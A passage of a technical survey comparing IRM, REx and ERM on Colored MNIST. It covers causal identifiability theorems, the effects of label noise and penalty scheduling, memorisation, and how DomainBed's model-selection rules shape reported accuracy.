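If IRM is unaffected by how often inputs occur, its penalty should make little difference when only those frequencies change. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* by comparing IRMv1 with ERM on four versions of Colored MNIST.

Their covariate-shift version has no label noise, so the digit always determines the label. They gave each digit a random colour, then kept images whose colour matched the label with probability 0.9 or 0.8 in the two training domains and 0.1 at test. They kept mismatched images with probability 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test. Colour therefore predicts the label well in training but poorly at test.

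In the confounded version, colour depends on whether the label was flipped. Colour alone then does not predict the label, but a network can combine it with the digit by reading the digit and reversing its answer when the colour indicates a flip. That rule is right 90% and 80% of the time in the training domains and 10% at test. The other two versions were the original dataset and a hybrid, in which colour depends on the label for 80% of images and on the flip for the rest.

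The table gives test accuracy in percent for three amounts of training data.

| | ERM, 1,000 images | IRMv1, 1,000 | ERM, 10,000 | IRMv1, 10,000 | ERM, 60,000 | IRMv1, 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 52.7 | 57.2 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 91.9 | 90.4 |
| Original | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 28.0 | 67.2 |
| Confounded | 34.8 | 34.4 | 33.1 | 40.7 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid | 34.6 | 33.0 | 37.9 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 67.2 |

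Under covariate shift, neither ERM nor IRMv1 was clearly better, and which one scored higher changed as the amount of data grew. IRMv1 did better on the other three versions, but only with enough data. With 5,000 images or fewer, it did about as badly as ERM even on the original dataset. On the confounded version it scored 55.1%, little better than guessing. Training was unequal, with ERM running for 100 passes through the data and IRMv1 for 1,000 steps, but ERM's low scores on the original dataset agree with the earlier ones.

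Ahuja and colleagues also prove that the two methods should tie under covariate shift. Let H be the number of candidate models, L a bound on the loss and δ the accepted probability of failure. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk, it is enough for ERM to have

(8L²/ν²) · ln(2H/δ)

examples. For IRM the 2 becomes a 4, provided H is large. With a million candidate models and δ = 0.05, that is about 4% more data. The proof assumes that every domain covers the same range of inputs, which is exactly what fails in the REx variants at p = 0.

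Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, removed the label noise from the standard recipe and kept the flip rates. The label is then always the shape class, so this gives the same distribution as Ahuja and colleagues' selection procedure. ERM again beat IRMv1, scoring 92.7% to 91.0%. This lead of 1.7 points is close to the 1.5 points in Ahuja and colleagues' largest run. A greyscale model reached 97.9%, so colour still reduced accuracy somewhat, and the IRMv1 penalty did not prevent this.

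These experiments support half of the explanation for REx's advantage, that IRM gains nothing from covariate shift. They don't show whether REx does gain from it, because neither paper tested REx. This version of Colored MNIST would also be a poor test of REx, because a model that reads digits perfectly has zero risk in every domain. With enough data, ERM, IRM and REx should therefore all learn the same model.

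### Changing the strength of the signals

Choe and colleagues also changed the rest of the experimental setup. They used a penalty weight of 10,000 and averaged each result over ten runs.

IRMv1 needs only a small difference between the training domains' flip rates. Choe and colleagues kept the average flip rate at 0.2 and widened the gap between the two domains. IRMv1 beat chance once the gap reached 0.05, with flip rates of 0.225 and 0.175, and its accuracy rose towards the greyscale model's 70.6% as the gap widened further.

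The penalty also helped when colour was the weaker signal. With flip rates of 0.45 and 0.35 and the usual label noise, colour predicts the label correctly only 60% of the time in training. An ideal ERM model would follow shape whenever the two disagreed and score 75% at test. The ERM networks scored 61.6%, so they relied on colour far more than the ideal model would. IRMv1 scored 71.6%, the same as the greyscale model. This benefit would not appear in calculations that assume unlimited data.

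Spreading the data over more training domains made little difference. With flip rates between 0.1 and 0.3, IRMv1 scored 70.1% with two domains and 68.4% with ten. Adding classes, each with its own colour, lowered its accuracy more, from 67.6% with two classes to 62.0% with five and 58.6% with ten, while the greyscale model stayed near 72%. Choe and colleagues suggest that the penalty may work less well when it sums squared derivatives over many outputs.

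Their last change made shape unstable too, by letting the label noise differ between the training domains. The noise averaged 0.25, and the colour flip rates stayed at 0.2 and 0.1. With a noise gap of 0.05, IRMv1 scored 70.4%, compared with 66.2% when the noise was equal. At a gap of 0.1, shape varied as much as colour did, and accuracy fell to about 50%. At larger gaps, accuracy fell further towards ERM's level, as the networks came to rely on colour, which was by then the more stable feature.

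## When do equal risks pick out the right predictor?

In Choe and colleagues' experiments, IRMv1 stopped working once the label noise differed enough between training domains. V-REx is also vulnerable to unequal noise, because equal risks identify the right predictor only under assumptions about what changes between domains. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* states these assumptions in terms of causal models.

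A *structural equation model* computes each variable with its own equation, from the variable's direct causes and independent noise. No variable can cause itself, even through other variables. An *intervention* replaces one or more equations and leaves the rest unchanged. In Colored MNIST, changing the colour flip rate is an intervention on colour, because it alters only the equation that computes colour from the label. Painting every digit red would be a more drastic intervention, because colour would then carry no information about the label.

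### Equal risks in a linear model

The REx paper proves two theorems about a strict version of the principle, which selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risks are exactly equal in all domains. Both rest on three assumptions:

- The inputs include every direct cause of Y.
- The domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, so the equation for Y never changes.
- Y is equally hard to predict at every input, even for a model that knows the true equation.

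Without the third assumption, even the correct predictor could have unequal risks, because an intervention can change how often the harder inputs occur. Standard Colored MNIST meets this assumption because every digit has the same chance of a flipped label.

In the first theorem, all the equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the loss is squared error. For each input, the domains include three interventions that each fix it at a different value. The REx predictor then has exactly the causal coefficients, which are zero for every input that is not a direct cause of Y.

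The proof starts from a predictor with at least one wrong coefficient. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, take one that causes none of the others, and let δ be the error in its coefficient. If an intervention fixes this input at x, the prediction error is δx + U, where U combines the noise in Y with the errors from the other inputs. U has the same distribution for every x, because the chosen input doesn't affect anything in it. The risk is therefore

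δ²x² + 2δx·E[U] + E[U²]

This is a quadratic in x, so at most two values of x can give the same risk. Three interventions can therefore all give equal risks only if δ is zero, which contradicts the starting assumption.

For example, suppose X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and all three have mean zero. Consider the predictor Ŷ = X2. Setting X2 to x has no effect on Y, so the squared-error risk is x² plus the variance of Y. The risk is the same for x = 1 and x = −1, so requiring equal risks across these two interventions doesn't rule out the predictor. Adding a third intervention at x = 2 does, because the risk there is higher by 3.

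The argument adapts one by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires the whole distribution of errors to match across domains, whereas the REx theorem requires only the average squared error to match. But the REx theorem needs many domains, and with 20 inputs it requires 60 interventions. The IRM theorem requires 40 domains in its worst case.

Later results relax these conditions. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) requires only the equation for Y to be linear and does not prescribe particular interventions. Its condition is that no wrong set of coefficients has equal risks at or below the risk of the causal predictor. If none of the inputs is an effect of Y, this reduces to the usual condition for linear regression, that the inputs are not redundant. ERM would then find the causal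 predictor too, so interventions matter most for inputs that are effects of Y.

In *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) study the MM-REx objective for linear regression, which they call NegDRO. Their domains differ in the disturbances added to the inputs. Two such domains can be enough to identify the causal coefficients, however many inputs there are. The negative weights make the problem non-convex, but under the paper's conditions every stationary point is a global optimum, so gradient methods can find the causal solution. The result also holds when a hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. Regressing Y on its true causes can then give the wrong coefficients, so matching the average of Y given its causes would not be enough.

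Both results assume that the noise in Y has the same variance in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues point out that any method that uses equal risks to find causes needs this assumption, since otherwise the causal predictor has unequal risks.

### What the second theorem adds

The REx paper's second theorem drops the assumption of linearity and allows any predictor that outputs a probability distribution for Y. It requires a loss, such as cross-entropy, that only the true distribution minimises. If the domains include every possible intervention on the inputs, the REx predictor gives the true causal distribution of Y at every input.

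The proof uses the assumption of equal difficulty, which means that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain. Any other predictor gives a different distribution at some input x, so it has a higher risk than the causal predictor in the domain that fixes the inputs at x. If its risks are equal across domains, they are all higher than the causal predictor's, so it does not satisfy the REx principle.

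No one could collect data from all these domains, because there are infinitely many when an input is continuous. Having all that data would also make REx mostly unnecessary, since the domain that fixes the inputs at x already shows how Y behaves there. The REx paper presents the theorem only as an insight into how equal risks relate to causes. It adds that ERM could still fail in this setting, because its solution depends on how much data comes from each domain. If almost all the data came from the two Colored MNIST training domains, ERM would still learn to use colour.

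### Which source of noise changes?

The three-variable regression model used earlier, in which X1 causes Y and X2 is a noisy measurement of Y, shows what happens when each source of noise varies separately. Let N1, N_Y and N2 be the noise terms in X1, Y and X2, with variances v_1, v_Y and v_2. The predictor is aX1 + bX2, and its squared-error risk is

(a + b − 1)²·v_1 + (1 − b)²·v_Y + b²·v_2

If a variance changes between domains, the risks stay equal only when its multiplier is zero. When several variances change, this assumes that they vary independently enough that their effects don't cancel. The table shows which features the best acceptable rule uses under each principle.

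| Noise that varies | Equal risks | Zero IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| N2 | X1 | X1 |
| N_Y | X2 | X1, or in some cases mainly X2 |
| N1 | both | both |
| N1 and N2 | X1 | X1 |
| N1 and N_Y | X2 | X1 |
| N2 and N_Y | no rule has equal risks | X1 |

When only the noise in X2 varies, the risks are equal only if b = 0, and the risk is then lowest at a = 1, which is the causal rule. When only the noise in Y varies, the risks are equal only if b = 1, and the risk is then lowest at a = 0. In that case REx predicts Y entirely from its effect, X2, which is the *anticausal* rule.

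When only X1's own variance changes, any rule with a + b = 1 has equal risks. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that REx picks X1 alone or X2 alone, whichever has the lower risk, and has no preference if their risks are the same. But a mixture of the two has a lower risk than either. With v_Y and v_2 both equal to 1, X1 alone and X2 alone each have a risk of 1, while ½X1 + ½X2 has a risk of ½. This mixture is also the ERM solution. This is a case of pure covariate shift, because Y depends on X1 and X2 in the same way in every domain, so neither penalty discourages the use of X2.

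The anticausal rule is sometimes the better choice. It fails if the measurement X2 becomes noisier, but its risk stays at v_2 however noisy Y becomes, while the causal rule's risk rises with v_Y. Eastwood and colleagues therefore argue that equal risks are the better aim when the noise in Y varies and the goal is stable performance rather than knowledge of the causes. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the noise in Y stays within a finite range but allow any change to X2. Under that assumption, only the causal rule has a finite worst-case risk.

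IRM's selection of the causal rule also has an exception. If only v_Y varies, and v_1 is at least four times v_2, another rule passes the IRMv1 test exactly. With v_1 = 10 and v_2 = 1, that rule is about −0.11X1 + X2. Its risk is 1.13 whatever v_Y is, so IRM selects it over the causal rule when the average v_Y exceeds 1.13. The rule also satisfies the original IRM constraint if the noise is Gaussian. It fails the IRMv1 test if X1's variance changes too, so IRM needs variation in the inputs as well as in the noise.

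### The simulations

The REx paper tested this on the simulations that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM, with ten causes and ten effects of Y. In some versions a hidden variable influenced everything, and in some the model received only scrambled mixtures of the inputs. Each of the three training domains had 1,000 examples. In half of the set-ups the noise in the effects varied between domains, and in the other half the noise in Y varied, with variances of 0.04, 4 and 25. The largest variance was 625 times the smallest, a severe test for a method that assumes equal noise.

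The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients over seven runs, for the versions with no hidden variable and no scrambling. The coefficients of the effects should be zero.

| | IRM | REx | REx with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the effects varies: causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| Noise in the effects varies: effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Noise in Y varies: causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
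| Noise in Y varies: effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

When the noise in the effects varied, both methods came close to the causal coefficients, with errors below 0.01, including when the inputs were scrambled or there was a hidden variable. When the noise in Y varied, IRM's errors remained small, but REx put large weights on the effects. With scrambled inputs, REx's error on the causes was 7.76, compared with 0.04 for IRM.

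The three-variable model may also help explain why REx's error was so large. If Y affects X2 with strength w instead of 1, equal risks force X2's coefficient to be 1/w, so the wrong coefficient is large when the effect is weak.

The last column shows an attempt to correct for Y being harder to predict in some domains. The program subtracted the variance of Y from each domain's risk before comparing the risks. This reduced the error of 19 to about 1, but it raised REx's other errors to between about 0.8 and 1.4, including in the set-ups where plain REx had worked.

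The three-variable model suggests why. The variance of Y is v_1 + v_Y, but the causal rule's risk is only v_Y, so subtracting the variance leaves −v_1. If v_1, the variance of X1, changes between domains, the correction makes a correct predictor look unstable. A model that always predicts zero has a risk equal to the variance of Y, so the correction makes it look perfectly stable. The right amount to subtract would be v_Y, but finding v_Y requires knowing the causal rule.

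### Noise in binary labels

IRM's advantage over REx in these results may not carry over to unequal label noise on Colored MNIST, because additive noise in a regression leaves the average of Y given its causes unchanged, while flipping a binary label moves that average towards zero.

In the two-bit version of the task, where shape and label are each +1 or −1, the average label for a shape of +1 is 0.5 in the domain with label noise 0.25 and 0.7 in the domain with label noise 0.15, so no single prediction from shape is right in both. The predictor 0.6·X1 uses only shape, and its prediction for a shape of +1 is midway between the two averages. As before, the loss is half the squared error.

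| | Label noise 0.25 | Label noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Average label when shape is +1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Risk of 0.6·X1 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| IRMv1 derivative | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The predictor is too confident in the first domain and not confident enough in the second, so IRMv1 penalises it. V-REx penalises it because its risks are unequal. Shape remains the best guide to the label in any domain where colour is uninformative, but neither penalty measures this. The penalties are based on losses and confidence, both of which depend on how noisy the labels are.

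The predictor that the penalties select instead depends on how label noise and colour noise are paired across the domains. Suppose first that the domain with noisier labels also has the less reliable colour, with flip rates of 0.2 and 0.1. The best predictor with exactly equal risks then has outputs close to zero and a risk of 0.498, barely below the 0.5 of a model that always outputs zero. The best predictor with zero IRMv1 penalty is about as useless, and is similar to the zero predictor that Kamath and colleagues obtained from slightly unequal domains.

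If the flip rates are swapped, so that colour is more reliable where the labels are noisier, the risks can be equal at a useful level, because shape's weakness in one domain offsets colour's weakness in the other. With a very large penalty weight, V-REx gives about 0.47·X1 + 0.45·X2, and IRMv1 gives 0.48·X1 + 0.44·X2. Both have a training risk of about 0.20. If colour reverses at test, with a flip rate of 0.9 and label noise of 0.25, their risks rise to about 0.75 and 0.74, twice the risk of a predictor that uses only shape. When the features conflict, their predictions still follow shape, but the outputs are so close to zero that a small error in training could change their sign.

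So the regression simulations give no reason to expect IRM to do better than REx here. The extra noise in those simulations did not hurt IRM because it left the average of Y unchanged, whereas label flips change that average. These calculations apply in the limit of a very large penalty weight, and with a smaller weight the risk term would keep more of the shape feature. But they agree with IRMv1's failure in Choe and colleagues' experiments.

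### Can a better baseline correct for noise?

Unequal noise is also a problem for methods that minimise the worst training risk, such as group DRO. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) shows that, with squared error, minimising the worst risk can amount to learning only the noisiest domain's regression function.

One remedy is to replace risk with *regret*, a model's risk in a domain minus the lowest risk any available model can achieve there. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) minimises the largest regret. It constructs a case with one noiseless distribution and one whose noise alone contributes a risk of 0.25. Minimising the worst risk leaves a worst regret of 0.21, while minimising the worst regret reduces it to 0.03. The method is simple to run. As *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*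 (2024) explains, it trains a separate ERM model on each domain and subtracts that model's loss. That paper also proposes a robust method that adapts to unknown differences in noise.

*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) is closer to REx. It finds that in linear regression, unequal noise does not affect the regret method, which tends towards equal regrets across groups. This suggests a version of V-REx that penalises the variance of the regrets.

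On standard Colored MNIST, however, such a regret penalty would wrongly favour the ERM predictor, which relies mostly on colour, over the shape-only predictor. The best model for each training domain uses colour, so the shape-only predictor has regrets of 0.11 and 0.21 in the two-bit problem, even though its risks are equal. The ERM predictor has regrets of only about 0.005 and 0.006. The regression model has the same problem: with v_2 = 1, the causal rule has a regret of 0.5 when v_Y is 1 and 3.2 when v_Y is 4.

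Another approach uses *reward*, the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) uses reward instead of regret because regret becomes NP-hard to optimise under general constraints on the target domain. Reward also offsets differences in noise. But if Y has mean zero, using reward is the same as subtracting the variance of Y from the risk, which is the baseline that failed in the REx simulations.

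These methods were built to protect against the worst domain, so it makes sense for them to compare a model with the best model for each domain. REx would instead need to subtract the lowest risk attainable from the stable features alone, but a learner that could calculate that risk would already know which features are stable. The REx paper considers a suitable variant plausible but leaves it to future work, arguing that ruling out interventions on Y is not too restrictive.

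## How much do the results depend on tuning and stopping time?

Nearly every calculation so far concerns the best solution of an objective, regardless of how training reaches it. But on Colored MNIST, the same kind of network trained with the same penalty can end near 70% test accuracy, at 50% or at 10%, depending on when the penalty becomes strong, when training stops and which of many trained networks the experimenter keeps.

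### A weak penalty first, then a strong one

The first Colored MNIST results, in which both penalties gave just under 70% accuracy, came from training in two stages. For about the first 100 epochs, the penalty had a small weight, and the network learned much as it would under ERM. The weight then jumped to its final value, and the learning rate fell in proportion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls the timing of this jump critical for both REx and IRM. Replacing the jump with an exponential schedule gave significantly worse accuracy, though still above 50%.

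The paper varied the epoch at which the penalty weight jumped and measured test accuracy. If the jump came before the network had learned useful features, the penalty pushed the network towards a constant output, which is right half the time. If it came after the network had started to memorise images, the penalty had little effect. Test accuracy was highest when the jump came between these two points.

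A constant output of zero makes both penalties zero. From there, only the risk term drives learning, and the network learns colour first, which increases the penalty. V-REx had no trap near zero in the two-bit problem, but a network also has to learn shape from pixels, which takes longer. In the paper's runs, ERM reached 85% accuracy in training and 15% at test within a few epochs, roughly what colour alone would give, while its accuracy on greyscale images was still improving.

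Experimenters could time the jump in the penalty without looking at the test domain. The paper compared training accuracy with accuracy on held-out images in which colour matched the label 85% of the time, as in the pooled training data. Neither colour nor shape can lift accuracy above 85%, so a network that exceeds this on its training images must be memorising some of them. Test accuracy was highest when the penalty rose just as the gap between the two accuracies began to widen. The paper presents this timing rule only as a hypothesis, because it came from observing Colored MNIST runs and still needs testing on another task.

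### Memorised data satisfies both penalties

The same paper reports training a network with ERM alone and tracking both penalties without applying them. With enough training, both penalties fell towards zero, although nothing had discouraged the network from using colour.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a network gives the same confidence to the label of every training image, including the labels that the noise made wrong. Both domains then have the same risk, so the V-REx penalty is zero at any confidence. The IRMv1 penalty rises and then falls:

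| Confidence in every training label | Risk in each domain | IRMv1 penalty per domain at λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 263 |
| 78% | 0.248 | 775 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 483 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.5 |

The penalty pushes the network back towards a constant output when the network's confidence is below about 78%, and towards certainty when it is higher. A strong IRMv1 penalty can therefore prevent memorisation if introduced early, but encourage it if introduced late. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds a similar reversal in the gradient for a single image, where a strong penalty turns descent on the ordinary loss into ascent over a range of confidences.

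V-REx has no such barrier in this case, because its penalty discourages memorisation only when one domain's risk falls faster than the other's. The table shows an extreme case, since real networks don't fit all images equally well: colour makes most of them easy.

In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues prove that IRM has the same optimal solutions as ERM when the training set is finite and the network is large enough to fit it with zero loss. A network that has memorised the training set satisfies IRM's constraint because no other classifier can have a lower loss in any domain. It also has the lowest possible total risk, so it is an optimal solution however it classifies new images. The same holds for IRMv1, because the derivative of a non-negative loss is zero wherever the loss is zero. The paper also proves similar failures for REx.

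To measure how much a memorising network still uses colour, they also trained three-layer networks with ERM on 10,000 or 20,000 Colored MNIST images and tracked the share of test images whose predicted label could change with the colour. This share rose quickly, fell as the networks learned shape, and then settled at 60% to 70%. Meanwhile the penalty disappeared, and it did so sooner in wider networks and with less data. This may help explain why Ahuja and colleagues found IRMv1 no better than ERM with 5,000 images or fewer.

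If a network follows colour on 65% of test images and shape on the rest, its accuracy should be roughly 0.65 × 10% + 0.35 × 75%, or 33%. An ERM network that has memorised its training data can therefore score well above 10% at test while relying mostly on colour.

Lin and colleagues address this by basing the penalty on a range of plausible classifiers instead of a single one. For a given set of features, they estimate one probability distribution over classifiers from the pooled data and another from each domain. If the distribution fitted to a domain explains that domain's labels better than the pooled one does, the features still carry domain-specific information, and the penalty is positive. They report that this consistently beat existing IRM methods on four datasets. However, the method averages only over the final classifier. The feature extractor is still a single network and could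 itself memorise images.

The theorem shows that memorising networks are optimal solutions, but it doesn't show that training under a penalty reaches them. When *Understanding Domain Generalization* extended training on Colored MNIST to 20,000 steps, networks trained under a strong IRM or V-REx penalty did not severely memorise the wrong labels, whereas ERM and group DRO networks did. A strong penalty can apparently prevent severe memorisation if it is applied before memorisation begins, but it has little effect afterwards.

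### Does label noise explain the benefit?

*Understanding Domain Generalization* attributes the advantage of such penalties over ERM to their resistance to label noise. Its theory concerns a linear classifier with more input features than training examples, which can memorise every training example. Gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights, and memorising an example makes the weights larger. The choice between shape and colour therefore depends partly on how many examples the classifier would still have to memorise after using each one.

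In a set of 50,000 images where colour matches the true shape class 85% of the time and the labels have no noise, a classifier that relies on shape has nothing left to memorise, while one that relies on colour has 7,500 images left. If random noise then flips 25% of the labels, these numbers rise to 12,500 for shape and 16,250 for colour, which halves shape's advantage to 3,750 images. Because shape takes larger weights to learn than colour, this smaller advantage may not be enough for the classifier to rely on shape. The standard recipe adds the noise before the colouring, so colour follows the flipped labels. Colour then leaves only 7,500 images to memorise and shape still leaves 12,500, so colour requires both less memorisation and smaller weights.

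The paper tested the idea by varying the noise in the training domains. For each method, it trained networks for 5,000 steps with 20 random combinations of settings, then chose among the final networks using a small validation set from the test distribution. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with standard errors over three repetitions.

| Label noise | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
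| 0% | 97.1 ± 0.1 | 96.8 ± 0.3 | 96.7 ± 0.1 |
| 5% | 89.2 ± 0.6 | 89.5 ± 1.1 | 90.9 ± 0.8 |
| 10% | 77.8 ± 1.9 | 86.5 ± 3.8 | 84.1 ± 1.8 |
| 15% | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 76.6 ± 7.0 | 82.3 ± 3.1 |
| 25% | 39.5 ± 1.2 | 73.2 ± 9.1 | 57.8 ± 2.0 |

Without noise, the penalties don't help, as Ahuja and colleagues and Choe and colleagues also found in their noise-free experiments. As the noise increases, ERM's accuracy falls much faster than that of IRM or REx. At 10% noise, an ideal ERM model would already classify by shape, so in theory ERM's loss of accuracy there must come from finite data and memorisation, and the table supports this.

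At 25% noise, IRMv1's three repetitions have a mean of 73.2% and a standard error of 9.1, so at least one must have scored above 82%. A network that uses only shape could not score that high if a quarter of the test labels were wrong. The paper describes adding noise to the training domains, so the test labels may have been clean, which would raise the ceiling from 75% to about 97%. Otherwise, the selection must have picked a network that had partly learned the reverse colour rule. In either case, these scores are not comparable with those from the standard dataset.

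The paper also reports accuracy on the mislabelled training images as a measure of memorisation. At 25% noise, ERM reproduced 74.5% of the wrong labels, V-REx 41.2% and IRMv1 26.8%. IRMv1's lower figure would be consistent with the barrier in the earlier table, but at 5% and 15% noise V-REx memorised less than IRMv1. The measure is also ambiguous, because if colour follows the flipped labels, as in the standard recipe, a network that uses only colour reproduces about 85% of the wrong labels without memorising any images.

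### Choosing a network without seeing the test domain

An experimenter who trains 20 networks with different settings has to choose one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that this choice is part of the learning problem, and that a method without a rule for making it is incomplete. They built DomainBed, a shared body of code that runs many methods under the same conditions, and compared three selection rules:

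- **Training-domain validation** keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains on all but one of the training domains, measures accuracy on the remaining one, and repeats this for each. It then retrains the best settings on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation** keeps the network with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain.

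For each method and test domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings. It trains on 80% of each domain's images and uses the other 20% for model selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated this procedure three times. Each of the three Colored MNIST domains was used in turn as the test domain, and the score usually reported is the average over the three.

With training-domain validation, the methods score almost the same. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. The ERM and IRM figures come from the original version of DomainBed, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and the V-REx figure comes from the paper's own experiments. The 2021 version of DomainBed reports 51.5% for ERM, 52.0% for IRM and 51.8% for V-REx, which changes their order.

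The results for each test domain look very different from the average. These are the 2021 figures, in percent:

| Selection rule and method | Test on +90% | Test on +80% | Test on −90% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains: ERM | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| Training domains: IRM | 72.5 | 73.3 | 10.2 | 52.0 |
| Training domains: V-REx | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| Leave one out: ERM | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
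| Leave one out: IRM | 46.7 | 51.2 | 23.1 | 40.3 |
| Leave one out: V-REx | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
| Test domain: ERM | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |
| Test domain: IRM | 72.0 | 72.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 |
| Test domain: V-REx | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |

Each average combines two scores near the 75% ceiling with one of about 10%, so no network here was guessing, even though an average of 52% is close to chance. Only the −90% column is the original Colored MNIST problem.

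The other two columns are easy even for ERM. When +80% is the test domain, the training domains are +90% and −90%. Colour matches the label in 90% of images in the first and 10% in the second, so it doesn't predict the label in the pooled data, and ERM has to use shape. When +90% is the test domain, colour matches the label in 45% of the pooled images, which is almost as uninformative. Averaging the three columns therefore mixes one problem that needs a penalty with two that don't, so a method that raised accuracy on −90% from 10% to 70% would raise its average by only 20 points.

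### Why leave-one-domain-out validation fails here

Leave-one-domain-out validation gives scores of about 50%, even though training-domain validation reaches 72% on the same problems. This is probably because Colored MNIST leaves only two domains for training. When +90% is the test domain, for example, a network trained on +80% alone learns to predict the label from colour and does badly on the validation domain, −90%, where colour matches the label in only 10% of images. A network trained on −90% alone learns the reverse rule and does badly on +80%. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so this validation method tends to select settings that prevent learning.

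With −90% as the test domain, the rule fails in the opposite way. It trains on +90% and validates on +80%, then swaps the two. Following colour works well both times, so the rule selects networks that follow colour.

This rule also can't evaluate either penalty properly with only two training domains. Each validation run trains on a single domain, where the variance of the risks is always zero and IRMv1 only measures whether the model's confidence suits that domain. IRM's 23.1% on the −90% domain has a standard error of 10.7, so it may reflect a single lucky repetition out of three.

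### What the test domain adds

Selecting on the test domain raises IRM's accuracy on the −90% domain from 10.2% to 58.5% and V-REx's from 10.2% to 55.2%. Part of this gain comes from the selection itself, since ERM's accuracy also rises, from 10.0% to 28.7%, when the experimenter picks whichever of 20 networks scores best on the test domain, with no change in training. But IRM and V-REx still beat ERM by about 30 and 27 percentage points under the same rule, many times their standard errors of 3.3 and 4.0. The search evidently produced networks that rely much less on colour, but training-domain validation didn't choose them.

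Both scores are below the 67% to 69% of the first comparisons. DomainBed trains a small convolutional network, which may memorise more easily than the original network. To limit access to the test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz evaluate only the final network from each of the 20 runs, so the stopping time cannot be chosen. They note that such results can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

DomainBed also searches a very wide range, drawing the penalty weight from between 0.1 and 100,000 and the length of the weak-penalty stage from between 1 and 10,000 steps, with each factor of ten equally likely. In a run of 5,000 steps, about one draw in 13 never reaches the strong stage, and one in four reaches it within ten steps. If success required a weight above 1,000 and a switch to the strong penalty between steps 100 and 1,000, one draw in 12 would qualify, and a search of 20 draws would contain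 no suitable one about 18% of the time. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that using more than 20 draws made no significant difference, but they checked this on PACS with ERM, which has no penalty to schedule.

### Is it cheating to select on the test domain?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it valid to compare methods using validation data from the test domain, because that domain is supposed to be unseen. They ask researchers who use such data to label their results clearly, say how they limited access to the test domain, and never compare those results with baselines tuned without it. The first Colored MNIST results for IRM and REx depended on access to the test domain.

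But training-domain validation can't give the penalties a fair test on this problem either. On held-out images from the two original training domains, following colour is right 85% of the time and following shape 75% of the time, so the rule discards any network on which a penalty has worked. It can always choose a network that follows colour instead, because the search includes weights so small that the penalty hardly matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that most methods can match ERM because some of their settings make them behave like ERM. The equal scores of about 10% therefore result from the selection rule and are little evidence of what a strong penalty does.

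The disagreement is about how the test domain relates to the training domains. Training-domain validation is based on the assumption that they are similar, in which case there is no reason to use either penalty. REx and IRM are designed for cases where the differences between the training domains may become much larger at test time, which removes the reason to select models by training-domain accuracy.

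A selection rule could use the second assumption without using data from the test domain. On Colored MNIST, four times the validation risk in the first training domain minus three times that in the second estimates the risk at a flip rate of 0.5, where colour is useless. This estimate is 0.83 for the ideal ERM model and 0.56 for the shape-only model. With DomainBed's validation sets, the sampling error would be only about 0.03, so the rule would choose the shape-only model. The user would still have to decide how far to extrapolate, which is the same judgement that MM-REx requires when setting b.

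Another rule, from *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023), selects the model that minimises a combination of validation loss and MMD loss, instead of the one with the highest validation accuracy. The MMD loss measures how much the distributions of the network's features differ between domains. The paper applied this rule to 12 methods in DomainBed, with 20 random settings each, and found that it consistently selected better models on Colored MNIST than training-domain validation did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention the REx paper's suggestion to tune on one dataset and apply the settings to another. This avoids using the test domain but works only if the two datasets need similar settings.

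### Later experiments on MNIST

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues), a recent approach, uses information that neither penalty uses, in the form of *invariant pairs*. Each pair consists of two inputs that share the relevant content but differ in something the prediction should ignore, such as the same bird in front of two backgrounds. A fixed, pretrained network turns every input into a list of features. GRIT takes the difference between the features of each pair, finds the few directions in which these differences are largest, and removes those directions from all the features. It then trains a classifier on what remains, with ERM or any other compatible objective.

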